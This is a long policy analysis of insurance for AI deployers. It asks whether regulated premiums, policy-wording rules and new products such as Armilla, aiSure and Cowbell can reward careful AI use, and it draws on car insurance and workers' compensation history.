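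Prices based on an AI system's score can be accurate only if a better score means fewer or smaller claims, and nobody seems to have published a study showing that it does. There is good reason to expect a weak link. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) argues that insurers should not set one price for an AI product, since the loss depends on what the system did and where it did it. An agent that makes one mistake in every hundred transactions has the same score wherever it is used, but over a thousand transactions it would lose $500 in a shop where a mistake costs $50 and $500,000 in a bank where a mistake costs $50,000.

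That paper proposes pricing each combination of customer, task and trace, where a trace is the record of the steps the agent took. The approach suits deployers better, because a trace could show whether a person reviewed the agent's decisions. But the insurer would have to see a customer's daily work, and cyber insurers' clients resisted that kind of intrusion. Small firms may object less if their software supplier sends the records automatically, as cloud providers now do for some cyber insurers.

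Insurers will also need to share what they learn. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that they supplement data from claims and lawsuits with public reports, and notes that language models are good at turning such reports into structured data. Insurers would still have to agree on common categories, and each has some reason to keep its best data private.

### Where Trout's reply succeeds

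Trout thinks the lack of data doesn't show that insurers can't price AI risk. No new risk has a loss history, and insurers priced nuclear accidents fairly well without one. AI is easier in one respect, since testers can cheaply attack a live AI system but not a reactor. Insurers also already know what a copyright suit or a public-relations scandal costs. This seems to answer the claim that insurers can know nothing. A deployer's insurer could use the results of test attacks to charge less to firms that choose a sturdier system, but these would reveal less about how a firm supervises the system after buying it.

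His point that crude premiums still discourage excessive use of AI holds only if the insurer measures use, and cyber insurers mostly measure revenue. If a law firm sends ten times as many documents through an AI system while its revenue stays the same, a premium based on revenue will not change. Insurers could fix this by asking how many cases or transactions the system handles, which is probably the cheapest improvement open to them.

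He is most convincing on conditions of cover. Insurers eventually agreed on some cyber controls even though hackers adapted to them, and he expects AI to involve fewer deliberate adversaries. If a few safeguards turn out to work for most deployers, insurers could require them long before they could calculate the right discount for them. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) gives a similar account of cyber insurance, in which insurers slowly gathered data and gave better advice, and regulators became more active after an attack on a major American oil pipeline.

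Trout doesn't claim that any of this will happen on its own. Like Schwarcz and Wolff, he wants governments to make companies disclose more about AI incidents and safeguards, and he also wants clearer liability. He and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, both recommend that insurers work through imaginary AI catastrophes, as the federal government already requires for terrorism. The two sides differ mainly in that Trout thinks better information would let insurers act as regulators, while Schwarcz and Wolff think the government should set the safety rules itself, even though it would face many of the same difficulties in choosing them.

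### Why free prices would not settle it

None of these obstacles comes from rate regulation. Some of the market may already be free of it. RAND found that no insurer had filed a standalone AI policy with state regulators, so the specialists who sell such policies probably sell them as surplus lines. If freedom to set prices were enough, their premiums should already vary with how carefully customers use AI. Outsiders can't easily check this, because insurers generally don't have to file surplus lines rates. Romanosky and colleagues could read the cyber formulas because insurers had filed them.

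An insurer that cannot tell the careful deployer from the careless one charges both $106,250, whether or not a regulator bans the precaution as a rating factor.

The result is similar if the insurer has partial knowledge. Suppose a questionnaire gives it enough confidence to offer a discount of at most 10%. The safety signal is then about $11,200, less than half the cost of the precaution. A rule that limits the higher premium to 20% above the lower one does not constrain this insurer, so repealing it would not help the careful firm. The rule would matter only if the insurer learned enough to justify a gap of more than 20%.

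## The dispute over regulating insurance rates

Limits on premiums would start to matter once insurers could tell careful AI deployers from careless ones. The long argument over car insurance and workers' compensation, whose premiums states have regulated for decades, is the best guide to what might happen then. Many economists think this regulation makes people less careful. Consumer advocates reply that unregulated insurers often base premiums on things that have nothing to do with care, and that a regulator can make them base premiums on conduct instead.

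### Why many economists oppose it

Harrington and Danzon think political pressure tends to turn rate review into a subsidy. When the cost of claims rises quickly, buyers press officials to hold premiums down, and they press harder if the law requires them to buy insurance. Insurers that leave a state must write off much of what they have invested there, so a regulator can keep rates too low for some time before many of them leave.

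Low regulated rates benefit the riskiest buyers most. In workers' compensation, they tend to help the most dangerous employers in each class, while safer employers pay more or lose the dividends that insurers used to give them. Harrington (2006) told a Senate committee that states often use insurance regulation "to redistribute income among insurance buyers", and that the public can rarely see them doing it.

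Harrington and Danzon describe three ways this could lead to more injuries. One is that lower rates shrink the dollar penalties in experience rating. An employer pays the whole cost of replacing a dangerous machine or making its staff follow safety rules, but if its premium does not fall to match, most of the benefit goes to other insured firms. They also expect injured workers to use more medical care and return to work later, presumably because their employers have less reason to manage the claim.

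Underpriced insurance also encourages risky activity. If dangerous firms pay less than they cost to insure, more of them stay in business, so a state can have more injuries even if no firm changes its methods. Similarly, underpriced AI insurance could lead firms to automate decisions that are not worth the risk. Harrington and Danzon acknowledge that the safer firms paying for the subsidy might become more careful, but they expect safety to fall overall.

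Finally, rate regulation may lead insurers to spend less on preventing losses. If a regulator lets premiums rise with expected claims but trims the allowance for expenses, a safety engineer's visit comes entirely out of the insurer's profit, while later premiums cover much of the cost of the accidents the visit would have prevented. Harrington and Danzon are unsure how often this happened, since many regulators in the 1980s refused increases for both claims and expenses. Insurers that handle policies for a residual market also have less reason to prevent losses, because they receive a fixed share of the premium, pay for any safety advice themselves, and keep only part of what it saves.

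Their history of workers' compensation suggests that the level of rates also matters. Before the 1980s, regulators generally set rates high enough that insurers wanted most employers as customers. This left insurers room to compete for the better employers by paying dividends and, where states allowed it, offering lower rates and schedule credits. When costs surged and rates lagged behind, insurers lost that room and cut back on all of these.

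Tennyson applies much of this reasoning to drivers. She adds that people file more claims, including exaggerated ones, when a claim has little effect on their premium. She reports a "near consensus among insurance scholars" that rate regulation mainly makes a reasonably competitive market less efficient.

Tennyson accepts some subsidies. If risky people go uninsured and leave others to pay for the harm they cause, everyone may be better off when careful buyers help pay for risky people's cover, provided that few careful buyers then drop their own. A careless AI deployer with few assets is one example. Cheap insurance would not make it careful, but its victims would be more likely to receive some compensation. Tennyson would limit such help to a subsidised residual market and leave other premiums mostly unregulated.

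### The case for regulation

Every state except New Hampshire requires motorists to buy insurance. In *What Works*, written for the Consumer Federation of America, Hunter, Feltner and Heller (2013) argue that this gives insurers unusual power, because customers who dislike the price cannot go without. *Regulating Insurance as a Public Utility* (2026) compares insurance more broadly with electricity and water, whose prices officials also review. Shearer, a defender of rate regulation quoted in the blog Property Insurance Coverage Law, points out that businesses need insurance too, so high prices are as much a problem for companies as for households.

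Requiring drivers to buy insurance does not by itself prove that prices will be too high. Drivers can still switch insurers, and insurers that compete for them cannot charge much above cost. The argument therefore depends on drivers not shopping around or insurers not competing. Hunter and colleagues claim both, saying that drivers rarely compare prices and that an exemption from federal antitrust law lets insurers share pricing tools. Tennyson replies that most insurance markets have many sellers, and that insurers' profits tend to fall when premiums rise fast, which is hard to reconcile with price-fixing.

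The two sides also describe California before 1988 differently. Rosenfield (1998), in *Background on Insurance Reform*, says that the state's laws shielded insurers from both competition and regulation. Rosenfield wrote Proposition 103, the ballot measure that replaced those laws. Jaffee and Russell treat the same market as essentially competitive, but they can see why it angered people. Car premiums rose 8% to 22% every year from 1982 to 1988, reaching almost two and a half times their starting level. In Los Angeles County, premiums were about 2.4 times the state average, though roughly 95% of insured cars had no injury claim against them in five years. One person could pay twice as much as someone across the street.

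The advocates also object to some of the factors insurers use to set premiums. Hunter and colleagues accept the use of driving records, because people who have driven badly tend to go on doing so. They object to credit scores, which in many states affect the premium more than driving does. Insurers can show that credit scores correlate with claims, but paying off a credit card does not make someone a safer driver.

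### How Proposition 103 ranks the factors

Californians passed Proposition 103 in November 1988 by 51% to 49%. According to Consumer Watchdog's *Text of Proposition 103*, it ordered insurers to cut rates to at least 20% below their level a year earlier, though the state's supreme court later ruled that each insurer must be able to earn a fair return. It also required prior approval of rates for both household and commercial policies, and made the insurance commissioner an elected official. The commissioner may not consider the level of competition when judging whether a rate is excessive.

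The law also ranks the rating factors it allows for car insurance. The driver's safety record must count most, followed by yearly mileage, years of driving experience, and then any other factor the commissioner approves as substantially related to the risk of loss.

Of driving record, mileage and driving experience, only the record directly measures care. Pricing by mileage gives people a reason to drive less, which also prevents accidents, but nobody can gain experience faster by being careful.

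Requiring insurers to give the driving record the most weight does not necessarily increase the reward for a clean record. Suppose that an insurer's premiums vary by up to $300 with the driver's record and by up to $600 with the neighbourhood. The insurer could comply by raising the $300 above $600 or by cutting the $600 below $300, but only the increase gives drivers more reason to take care. Hunter and colleagues say that California's rules have substantially reduced the effect of neighbourhood, so insurers there seem to have complied at least partly by cutting. The regulator also has to decide how to measure a factor's importance. Hunstad (1995), in *Measuring and Modifying the Effect of Auto Rating Factors*, simulated two methods for California and found no large difference in their overall effect.

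The law's good-driver discount works more directly. Insurers must charge qualifying drivers at least 20% less than they otherwise would, so a driver facing a $1,500 premium saves at least $300. To qualify, a driver must have held a licence for three years, have no more than one violation point, and not have caused an accident that injured someone. Insurers must also accept every driver who qualifies. The discount therefore gives drivers a financial reason to drive safely, whether or not insurers would have offered one themselves.

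Hunter and colleagues say that these rules gave Californians "exceptional incentives for safe driving" and so helped keep premiums down. The Consumer Federation of America's *30 Years and $154 Billion of Savings* (2018) reports that average spending on car insurance rose by 12.5% in California between 1989 and 2015, compared with 61.1% nationally. It calculates the $154 billion in savings by assuming that California would otherwise have followed the national trend. That assumption is generous, because spending in California had been 36% above the national average after years of steep increases, and some of the gap might have closed anyway.

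Insurers and their allies dispute the savings. Gausewitz (2014), in *Failing to Make the Case for Rate Regulation*, argued that an earlier estimate of $100 billion in savings relied on a faulty method. A study by Appel, commissioned by four associations of insurers, found that political uncertainty under Proposition 103 had cost drivers between $8.6 billion and $13 billion (Insurance Journal, 2001). Insurers credit the lower premiums to a 1988 court ruling that stopped accident victims from suing the other driver's insurer for handling a claim badly.

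Hunter and colleagues answer that the ruling could not have affected comprehensive cover, which pays for theft and other damage not caused by a collision. Its average premium fell by 17% in California while rising by 35% nationally. This is a good reply to the insurers, but safer driving cannot explain the fall either. Careful driving should have a much larger effect on premiums for collision cover, which pays for crash damage to the buyer's own car. Those premiums rose by 43.6% in California and 47.1% nationally, a small difference after two decades of supposedly exceptional incentives to drive safely.

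### Whom regulators favour

Both sides accept that regulation can go wrong, but they disagree about how. Thomason, Schmidle and Burton (2001), in *Workers' Compensation*, review three theories of what regulators do. In the oldest, regulators act in the public interest and try to set the price that a competitive market would reach. The economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually captures its regulator, because a few large firms with a lot at stake can organise more easily than thousands of customers. On that theory, insurance regulators would keep premiums high and competitors out.

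Sam Peltzman, another economist, allowed for either side to win. In Peltzman's model, a regulator tries to maximise a majority, M:

M = nf − (N − n)h

Here N is the number of voters and n is the number who gain from a rule. Each person who gains supports the regulator with probability f, and each of the others opposes the regulator with probability h.

In a hypothetical example, a rule gives 200,000 careless buyers a discount of $100 each, and 800,000 careful buyers pay for it at $25 each. If 30% of the careless buyers support the regulator as a result and 5% of the careful buyers object, the regulator gains 60,000 votes and loses 40,000. If 8% of the careful buyers object, the regulator loses 64,000 votes, for a net loss of 4,000. The public rarely notices such subsidies, which helps the regulator because careful buyers who never learn of the extra $25 will not vote against it.

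California has had both kinds of outcome under one law, Proposition 103. Hunter and colleagues report that insurers spent $63.8 million fighting the measure and lost to supporters who spent $2.9 million, which fits poorly with Stigler's theory. In 1994 the state elected an insurance commissioner, Chuck Quackenbush, who opposed the measure and had received an estimated $8 million from industry sources. Three of insurers' four most profitable years in the state between 1989 and 2011 came during his time in office.

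To make buyers easier to organise, the law also requires insurers to pay the costs of people who make a substantial contribution to a rate hearing. Consumer Watchdog, a group that uses this right, claims its challenges have saved consumers $7.35 billion since 2002.

Even a well-meaning regulator can set the wrong price, because information arrives late and reviews take time. Thomason and colleagues expect regulated rates to be too low when costs are rising and too high when costs are falling. AI deployers' losses could rise or fall quickly as more firms use the technology and the systems change.

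Whether regulators set rates too low or too high affects the reward for care. In the running example, suppressing all rates by 20% cut the safety signal from $37,500 to $30,000. A regulator who favours insurers and sets rates 20% too high would raise it to $45,000. Kaestner and Carroll argued in 1997 that regulation had encouraged safety in this way by pushing up workers' compensation prices. Harrington and Danzon reject that explanation because they find that regulators held rates down in the 1980s.

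Studies of workers' compensation prices do not settle which error is more common, because some found that regulation lowered premiums and others that it raised them. Thomason and colleagues think part of the reason may be that the effect itself varies with the state, the period and who has more influence. Their account suggests that AI deployers will have little influence at first, since they belong to many different trades and most have no shared interest in insurance. That could change if many small firms had to buy AI cover and found it expensive.

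### The facts in dispute

The dispute depends on five questions of fact. One is whether regulators control the price of AI coverage. Tennyson counted only seven states that actively regulated the rates of most commercial policies in 2006, compared with 38 that regulated workers' compensation rates in 1995, the latest figure she had. Many deployers may therefore never face the price limits that economists worry about. But she also notes that every state regulates the wording of policies. AI Central's *The coverage gap* names AIG, WR Berkley and Great American among the insurers that have asked state regulators to let them exclude AI claims. A state can therefore influence whether a policy covers AI even if it doesn't regulate the price.

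Hunter and colleagues say that demand for compulsory cover barely responds to price, but Jaffee and Russell estimate that a 10% rise in premiums reduces the number of insured cars in California by about 6%. An earlier study found nearly the same for Massachusetts. These estimates don't measure whether drivers take more care when doing so lowers their premiums. The two sides largely agree that drivers do, since the economists assume it in their warnings and the advocates assume it in praising the good-driver discount.

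The two sides disagree more sharply about whether low regulated rates lead to higher losses. Harrington and Danzon find that low rates did raise losses in workers' compensation, though some of the increase may be extra claims rather than extra injuries. Defenders of Proposition 103 answer that strict review need not push rates below cost. Insurers earned an average of 12.1% a year on car insurance in California between 1989 and 2011, against 8.6% nationally. Both sides could be right, because Harrington and Danzon studied 24 states other than California, at a time when regulators were not letting premiums rise as fast as costs.

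A ban on using credit scores to set car insurance premiums takes away no reward for driving well, but a ban on using direct measures of driving does. The Consumer Federation of America's *Billionaire's Twitter Comments on Telematics Show Consumer Interest Is Not a Priority* (2022) defends California's rule that car insurers may collect mileage but not speed or hard braking, at least until the state has set privacy and pricing rules. This position is uncomfortable for people who want premiums to depend on conduct. A regulator of AI insurance would face the same choice over records that show whether a person checked a system's decisions. Direct records of conduct matter more for AI than for driving, because police and courts record bad driving but no public body records careless deployment of AI.

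Lastly, the two sides disagree about what happens when insurers dislike the regulated price. Tennyson expects them to leave, so fewer firms compete and the residual market grows. Hunter and colleagues point out that California's residual market for cars shrank instead, from 8.4% of insured drivers in 1989 to 621 cars in 2012. They concede that residual markets shrank in most other states too, and California's insurers have to accept good drivers anyway.

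Neither experience transfers easily to AI. Tennyson lists residual markets for car, workers' compensation, malpractice, home and health insurance, but none for general business liability. A firm whose insurer excludes AI from its general liability cover would have to find a specialist policy or bear any AI losses itself. If it had no such policy, no insurer would charge it more for using AI carelessly.

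## How much of AI deployers' insurance has a regulated price

Few AI deployers have a separate policy for AI. When their systems harm someone, the claim usually goes to a policy they bought for another purpose, and the rules for that policy determine how much officials control its price. Allen's CSIS report describes which policies still tend to pay. General liability insurance, which covers a firm against claims by the public, may pay for injuries and damaged property. Cyber insurance may pay for breaches of privacy, and employment practices insurance may pay for discrimination by a hiring tool. Malpractice, workers' compensation and car insurance may also have to pay when AI contributes to an ordinary medical mistake, workplace injury or crash.

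The table below shows how American states treat these policies. It is based mainly on NAIC's August 2025 chart of rate filing rules and leaves out many exceptions.

| Cover | Example of an AI loss | How states treat the rates | Do exemptions for large buyers apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' compensation | A robot injures a warehouse worker | Prior approval of at least part of the rate in about half the states | Often not |
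| Medical malpractice | Triage software sends a patient home too soon | Prior approval in some states, and in others only for larger increases | Often not |
| Personal car | A driver-assistance system fails to brake | Prior approval in about a dozen states | No |
| Commercial car | A delivery van's software causes a crash | Filing without prior approval in most states | Often |
| General and professional liability | A law firm's AI system invents a precedent | Filing without prior approval in most states | Often |
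| Cyber | An AI agent leaks customers' records | Nearly two-thirds of premiums go to surplus lines insurers, mostly free of rate approval | Often |
| Stand-alone AI cover | A chatbot makes a costly promise | Probably surplus lines in most cases | Rarely needed |

### Where states still approve rates

States control workers' compensation prices most closely, though often only in part. Nevada approves the loss costs, which are the part of the rate that pays for claims. Each insurer then files its own multiplier for expenses and profit, and can use it after 15 days. If Nevada approved loss costs that were 20% too low, an insurer could restore its old premium by raising its multiplier by 25%, unless the state objected. Vermont regulates rewards for safety more directly. It requires prior approval of experience rating and schedule rating plans, so officials have a say in how much a good claims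 record or a safety programme lowers an employer's premium.

Malpractice rules vary more. Alabama, Alaska, New York and Washington require prior approval, while Connecticut requires it only for increases of 7.5% or more. NAIC's chart shows some filing rule that would cover malpractice in nearly every state, which is hard to reconcile with Grace's statement that most states do not require malpractice filings. Large hospitals cannot always avoid these rules, because the exemptions for large buyers in New York and Louisiana do not cover malpractice.

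Personal car insurance is the clearest case of political pricing, and people who drive with an assistance system are also AI deployers. Whether they can earn a discount may depend on which rating factors their state allows. Commercial vehicle insurance usually faces lighter rules. In South Carolina, for instance, an insurer can change its commercial car rates by up to 7% without prior approval.

Only a few states, including California, Hawaii, New York and North Dakota, generally require prior approval of rates for ordinary commercial liability insurance. Missouri collects commercial rates only for information, and Wyoming requires no filing unless its commissioner finds that a market is not competitive. California matters most among the prior-approval states because it is the largest U.S. insurance market and NAIC's chart lists no exemption there for large commercial buyers.

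Even where a state approves commercial rates, it may not be holding them down. Grace compared New York with Texas before and after 2011, when New York freed many large buyers' policies from approval. New York filings cleared about 27 days sooner, but rates fell only slightly, and the fall could have been chance. In 2023, insurers in states that had not deregulated commercial insurance raised rates by 5.6 percentage points less than their actuaries recommended. In states that had deregulated it, the gap was 4.7 points, and again the difference could have been chance. (The second average includes one impossible value of −9,710, though dropping it would move the average by only about a quarter of a point.)

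Grace wrote for an insurers' trade group that had reason to want evidence of price suppression, so the small differences are fairly persuasive. However, the 2023 figures cover business packages, property, commercial cars, malpractice and workers' compensation, not stand-alone liability or cyber policies. They also come from one year, and officials face the most pressure to refuse increases when costs surge.

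### Buyers and insurers outside the system

Many deployers buy insurance under lighter rules than their state's general ones. According to NAMIC, an insurers' trade group, more than half the states passed laws between 1998 and 2001 that exempted policies for sophisticated commercial buyers from the usual rate and wording requirements. A state may define such buyers by their premium, revenue, number of employees or use of a professional risk manager.

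The thresholds can be low. Insurance Journal's *N.Y. Loosens Regulations for Large Commercial Insureds* (2011) reported that New York's rule covered companies that pay more than $25,000 a year in commercial premiums, though Grace lists further conditions on size and staff. In Louisiana, insurers file only for information if the buyer pays $10,000 or more. The firm in the running example pays between $87,500 and $125,000 for its AI risk alone, so it would meet both premium thresholds. A firm one-hundredth the size would pay at most $1,250 for its AI risk and would qualify only if it also bought a good deal of other insurance.

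Except for workers' compensation, Michigan's *Commercial Filing Exemption* lets an insurer skip filing if it prints a prominent notice on the policy.

Small deployers therefore face most of the price regulation. Grace found that business owners' policies, which bundle several kinds of cover for small firms, need prior approval more often than larger packages do. Small firms' premiums are also too small to pay for inspections, so even unregulated prices would give them only a weak signal about safety.

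Other deployers buy surplus lines insurance, which is sold outside the licensed market. *The 2025 Surplus Lines Industry* (Daleo and Wilson, 2026) puts surplus lines premiums at $143.3 billion in 2025, up from $42.6 billion in 2016. The 2025 figure was about 12% of American property and casualty insurance, the broad category that includes everything in the table. Liability policies made up $63.7 billion of the 2025 total, far more than any other kind of cover.

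Surplus lines are much more important in cyber insurance. AM Best, a company that rates insurers' finances, reported that these insurers collected nearly two-thirds of American cyber premiums in 2025. *US Cyber-Insurance Premium Growth Slows as Surplus Lines Expand* (2026) gives AM Best's total as $7.5 billion, less than half of Abraham and Sharkey's figure, which may be worldwide. Surplus lines insurers mostly sell dedicated cyber policies, while licensed insurers mostly add a little cyber cover to other policies through an endorsement, a clause that changes what a policy covers.

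The average dedicated policy cost $2,287 and the average endorsement $151, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth*. In the running example, an unregulated insurer charges the careful firm 30% less, which would save a buyer about $690 on the average dedicated policy and $45 on the average endorsement. Hardly any firm would change how it works to save $45, whether or not the state had approved the rate.

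Price regulation may be one reason why buyers leave the licensed market. In *AI should inform underwriting decisions, not make them* (Sellers 2026), Justin Camara, who runs the American business of the specialist insurer CFC, lists AI, the growth of digital businesses and the limits of state regulation as reasons why surplus lines insurers are taking on more risks. CFC gains if buyers believe this. But if Camara is right, a state that tried to hold down the price of AI cover at licensed insurers might end up controlling the price of very little of the AI cover sold.

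### Policies sold for AI

The oldest dedicated product in CSIS's account is aiSure, which the German reinsurer Munich Re has sold since 2018. The insurer and the buyer agree on a target for an AI system, such as an error rate, and the policy pays if the system does worse. Munich Re tests the system itself, as it did with a mortgage-screening tool. Such a policy can reward a firm for choosing a reliable system, which is less likely to miss its target. It gives the firm less reason to supervise the system well, unless the target measures the decisions customers receive after staff review.

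Armilla covers a wider range of failures, including false statements by a chatbot and breaches of AI regulations. Lloyd's' *Armilla AI* describes it as a coverholder, a firm that sells policies on behalf of the insurers at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, so those insurers carry the risk. Armilla raised its limit to $25 million per organisation in January (Armilla AI, 2026). Chaucer, one of its backers at Lloyd's, sells its own cyber cover alongside Armilla's policy. Chaucer's policy pays for hacking and outages, and Armilla's pays when an AI system makes a costly mistake without a cyber incident. Agreed rules divide a claim between the two, so a deployer's AI errors do not use up its cyber cover.

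Testudo, another Lloyd's coverholder, sells cover for lawsuits over generative AI to medium and large companies. Apollo, Atrium and QBE back it, and Atrium gives the limit as $9.25 million. According to Reinsurance News (2025), Testudo collects data on AI lawsuits to identify risks that ordinary underwriting might miss. In its data, California, Illinois, New York, Texas and Delaware have the most AI litigation. Such data would help an insurer tell states or industries apart more than it would help tell careful deployers from careless ones in the same industry.

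Lloyd's insurers collected $24.1 billion in American surplus lines premiums in 2025, so Armilla's and Testudo's American policies are probably surplus lines too. This fits RAND's finding that no insurer had filed a stand-alone AI policy with state regulators.

AIUC, which requires its customers to meet its own safety standard, offers the highest limit that CSIS mentions, $50 million. Others address AI in existing policies. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026. Applicants to Beazley, a large cyber insurer, must answer standard questions about how they govern AI. In September, Beazley also announced new endorsements for businesses' own use of AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026). The cyber insurer Coalition announced a similar set on 2 December, Insurance Journal reported. An endorsement generally falls under the same regulatory regime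 as the policy it changes, so the same AI wording could need state approval in a small firm's licensed policy but not in a surplus lines policy.

Limits of $25 million to $50 million are ample for most deployers, at 25 to 50 times the $1 million claim in the running example, though they look small against the billions that AI developers might owe. Eligibility is the harder problem for deployers. CSIS notes that an endorsement from the insurer AXA XL covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models but not those that use an outside service such as ChatGPT. The insurer can check how a company tests its own model, but not how an outside supplier does. Most clinics, shops and law firms use outside suppliers.

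Insurers have begun to sell to such firms. In November, Cowbell announced a stand-alone policy for smaller American businesses that let AI agents act for them, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). Premiums for small firms would matter more to politicians than Munich Re's contracts with lenders, because small firms far outnumber lenders.

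### Approving the price and approving the wording

A state may leave an insurer's prices alone and still control the wording of its policies. NAIC's *Form Filing Methods for Property/Casualty* (2024) shows that about 30 states require prior approval of wording for at least some commercial buyers, far more than require it for commercial liability rates. Wyoming does not require insurers to file rates in competitive markets, but they must submit policy wording at least 45 days before using it. Arizona lets insurers charge new rates and file them up to 30 days later, but it reviews wording in advance.

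A state can also regulate prices without requiring insurers to file their policy wording. Hawaii requires prior approval of property and casualty rates, but the NAIC lists no provision there for filing wording. South Dakota exempts commercial wording from filing, and Massachusetts does the same for policies that insure a business. Tennyson's observation that every state regulates wording is therefore too broad for commercial insurance today.

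State control over policy wording matters because some of the most promising ways to make deployers careful do not involve the price. For example, an insurer might want a policy to pay only if a person reviewed the AI system's riskier decisions. A state that approves wording could refuse this condition even if it lets the insurer charge what it likes. Officials might object that small firms would not understand the condition, or that insurers would use it to avoid paying valid claims. If the state refused, the insurer could reward the review only with a discount, which would have to be large enough to cover the cost of the review.

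So far, regulators have given insurers considerable freedom in how they word policy terms about AI. CSIS cites a report that state commissioners approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses. These approvals are weak evidence of how commissioners would treat a safety condition, because an insurer that excludes AI does not have to decide after a loss whether the customer was careful enough.

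Regulators usually control neither the rates nor the wording of large buyers' insurance. Kansas, Pennsylvania and Virginia exempt these buyers' policies from filing requirements for both. Surplus lines insurers are also mostly free to write their own wording. An insurer could test strict conditions on large deployers first, but it would need many more approvals to extend them to small ones.

### Europe and China

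European insurers have more freedom over both prices and policy wording. Article 181 of Solvency II, the European Union's main insurance directive, bars member states from requiring prior approval of premium scales or policy conditions for non-life insurance. They may not require approval of premium increases either, except as part of a general system of price controls. If a country makes a type of insurance compulsory, it may ask to see the policy conditions before insurers use them, but the article gives it no similar right over premiums. An EU country could require clinics to insure their AI systems, but it could not single out those premiums for approval.

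A European insurer may still have little reason to reward care, because its premiums depend on what courts make deployers pay. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. A revised product liability directive now covers software, but the law professor Andrea Bertolini, quoted by CSIS, thinks it keeps the limits that made the old one largely ineffective. Europe is therefore a useful test of what price freedom can achieve by itself. If European insurers also charge careful and careless deployers the same, rate regulation cannot be the main obstacle.

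China promotes AI insurance as part of its industrial policy. In March 2026 four government bodies issued 20 guidelines on insurance for science and technology, with AI among the priorities. The guidelines call for a national system of risk reserves, with pilot zones around Beijing, the Yangtze River Delta and the Greater Bay Area. The state-controlled insurer PICC has already piloted cover for claims that AI-generated content infringed copyright, misused a person's likeness or damaged a reputation. Technology insurance premiums grew by about 44% in 2025, compared with about 7.4% for the whole industry.

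CSIS does not describe how China sets the premiums, but the government could keep them low without formally capping any rate. It wants AI insurance to be affordable so that companies adopt AI faster, and it controls the largest insurer. It could tell that insurer to charge less or use public reserves to cover losses. Careful firms would then gain little from a discount that was a percentage of a very low premium, and nothing if officials preferred to charge every firm the same low price.

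American subsidies could have a similar effect. CSIS proposes a federal backstop for private insurers against catastrophic AI losses. It cites a report by AIUC and others, which warns that the existing federal backstop for terrorism insurance works as a subsidy and may have made people less careful. CSIS would reduce this problem by making companies and their industry pay first. In the AIUC report's sketch, roughly $500 million of private cover would pay first, then an industry pool, then the government, so an ordinary deployer's claim would never reach public money.

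### What could bring price controls

Higher prices alone may not lead to price regulation. Grace recalls the liability crisis of the 1980s, when cover became scarce enough for Congress to hold hearings. Many laws limiting lawsuits followed, and about a decade later most states were loosening their control of commercial rates. Cyber insurance also became much more expensive after the ransomware wave, and surplus lines insurers increased their share of the market. Prices then fell without a cap. By early 2026 they had dropped for eight quarters in a row, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). In both cases the buyers were businesses, and most could choose to go without cover.

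Insurance prices seem more likely to become political when the insurance is compulsory. Massachusetts became the first state to require car insurance in 1927, and its commissioner can still set car rates if the market is not competitive. States also require most employers to have workers' compensation insurance, and regulators often have to approve its rates even for large buyers. If a state required clinics to have AI insurance to be licensed, its lawmakers would share the blame for the premium.

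Current proposals for compulsory AI insurance, such as Trout's, mainly target developers. CSIS discusses another, in which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio calls on governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance modeled on that for nuclear power. Such plans would put little political pressure on ordinary deployers' premiums.

Private contracts could create some of the same pressure. If hospitals, banks and large retailers all required their suppliers to buy AI cover, a small supplier could not easily refuse, even without a legal requirement. For now, price does not seem to be the main thing deterring buyers. In a survey that CSIS cites, more than two-thirds of corporate insurance decision-makers said they would pay at least 10% more for explicit generative AI cover. But the question was hypothetical, and the same research identifies affordability as a problem for smaller businesses.

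Regulators could sometimes require prior approval of AI insurance prices without a new law. In Arkansas, Kentucky and Wyoming, some insurance is exempt from prior approval only while its market counts as competitive, so a commissioner could restore the requirement by finding that the market is not competitive. That finding might be easy to justify if only a few licensed insurers still covered AI. Alabama requires prior approval of any commercial rate filing that seeks an increase of 10% or more, so review would be automatic if a sudden rise in AI losses led insurers to seek an increase that large.

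Kentucky's rule also affects discounts. In workers' compensation, malpractice and some other lines, an insurer needs approval for rates that would change any customer's premium by more than 25% within a year, up or down. In the running example, the free premium falls by 30% when the firm takes the precaution, so an insurer would need the state's approval to introduce that discount in one of those lines.

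These rules mostly apply to licensed insurers, and much dedicated AI cover comes from surplus lines. But a state can regulate surplus lines prices too. Louisiana already makes surplus lines insurers, like licensed ones, file their rates for taxis and other public carriers. A state that made deployers buy AI insurance would have to decide whether a surplus lines policy met the requirement. If it did, surplus lines insurers could go on pricing the risk as they liked. If only licensed insurers' policies counted, the state could review the premium of every deployer the law covered.

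## Whether firms and drivers take more care when premiums reward it

Buyers may not take more care even if their premiums correctly reward it. There seems to be no research on whether AI deployers respond to their premiums, since few insurers have offered them a price that depends on how carefully they use AI. Economists have studied the question among employers for decades, and more recently among drivers.

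### Comparing large employers with small ones

Small employers' own accidents barely affect their workers' compensation premiums, so these firms show roughly how employers behave without experience rating.

A large firm may be safer than a small one because it spreads the cost of a safety engineer over more workers, so comparing their injury rates wouldn't isolate the effect of experience rating. Researchers instead look at what happens when a state raises the benefits it requires for injured workers. Reported injuries usually rise, since workers lose less by being hurt and gain more by claiming. But higher benefits also make each injury more expensive for an experience-rated employer, which gives it more reason to prevent injuries. If higher benefits raised reported injuries by 4% in small firms and 1% in large ones, the three-point difference would be an estimate of the effect of experience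 rating, even if large firms were already safer.

*Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries* (Ruser, 1985) applied this test to data on 25 American manufacturing industries from 1972 to 1979. Higher benefits raised injury rates less in larger firms, though the pattern was weaker for injuries that caused lost workdays. *Workers' Compensation and Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* (Ruser, 1991) followed individual workplaces from 1979 to 1984 and found the same pattern for lost-workday cases. The method assumes that workers in large and small firms respond the same way to higher benefits. Large firms' skill at contesting claims could also be mistaken for better safety.

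Bruce and Atkins (1993), in *Efficiency Effects of Premium-Setting Regimes under Workers' Compensation*, followed death rates in Ontario's forestry and construction industries instead of comparing firms of different sizes. The province had replaced flat premiums with experience rating in both industries, and they reported strong support for their prediction that the change would lead firms to put more into safety.

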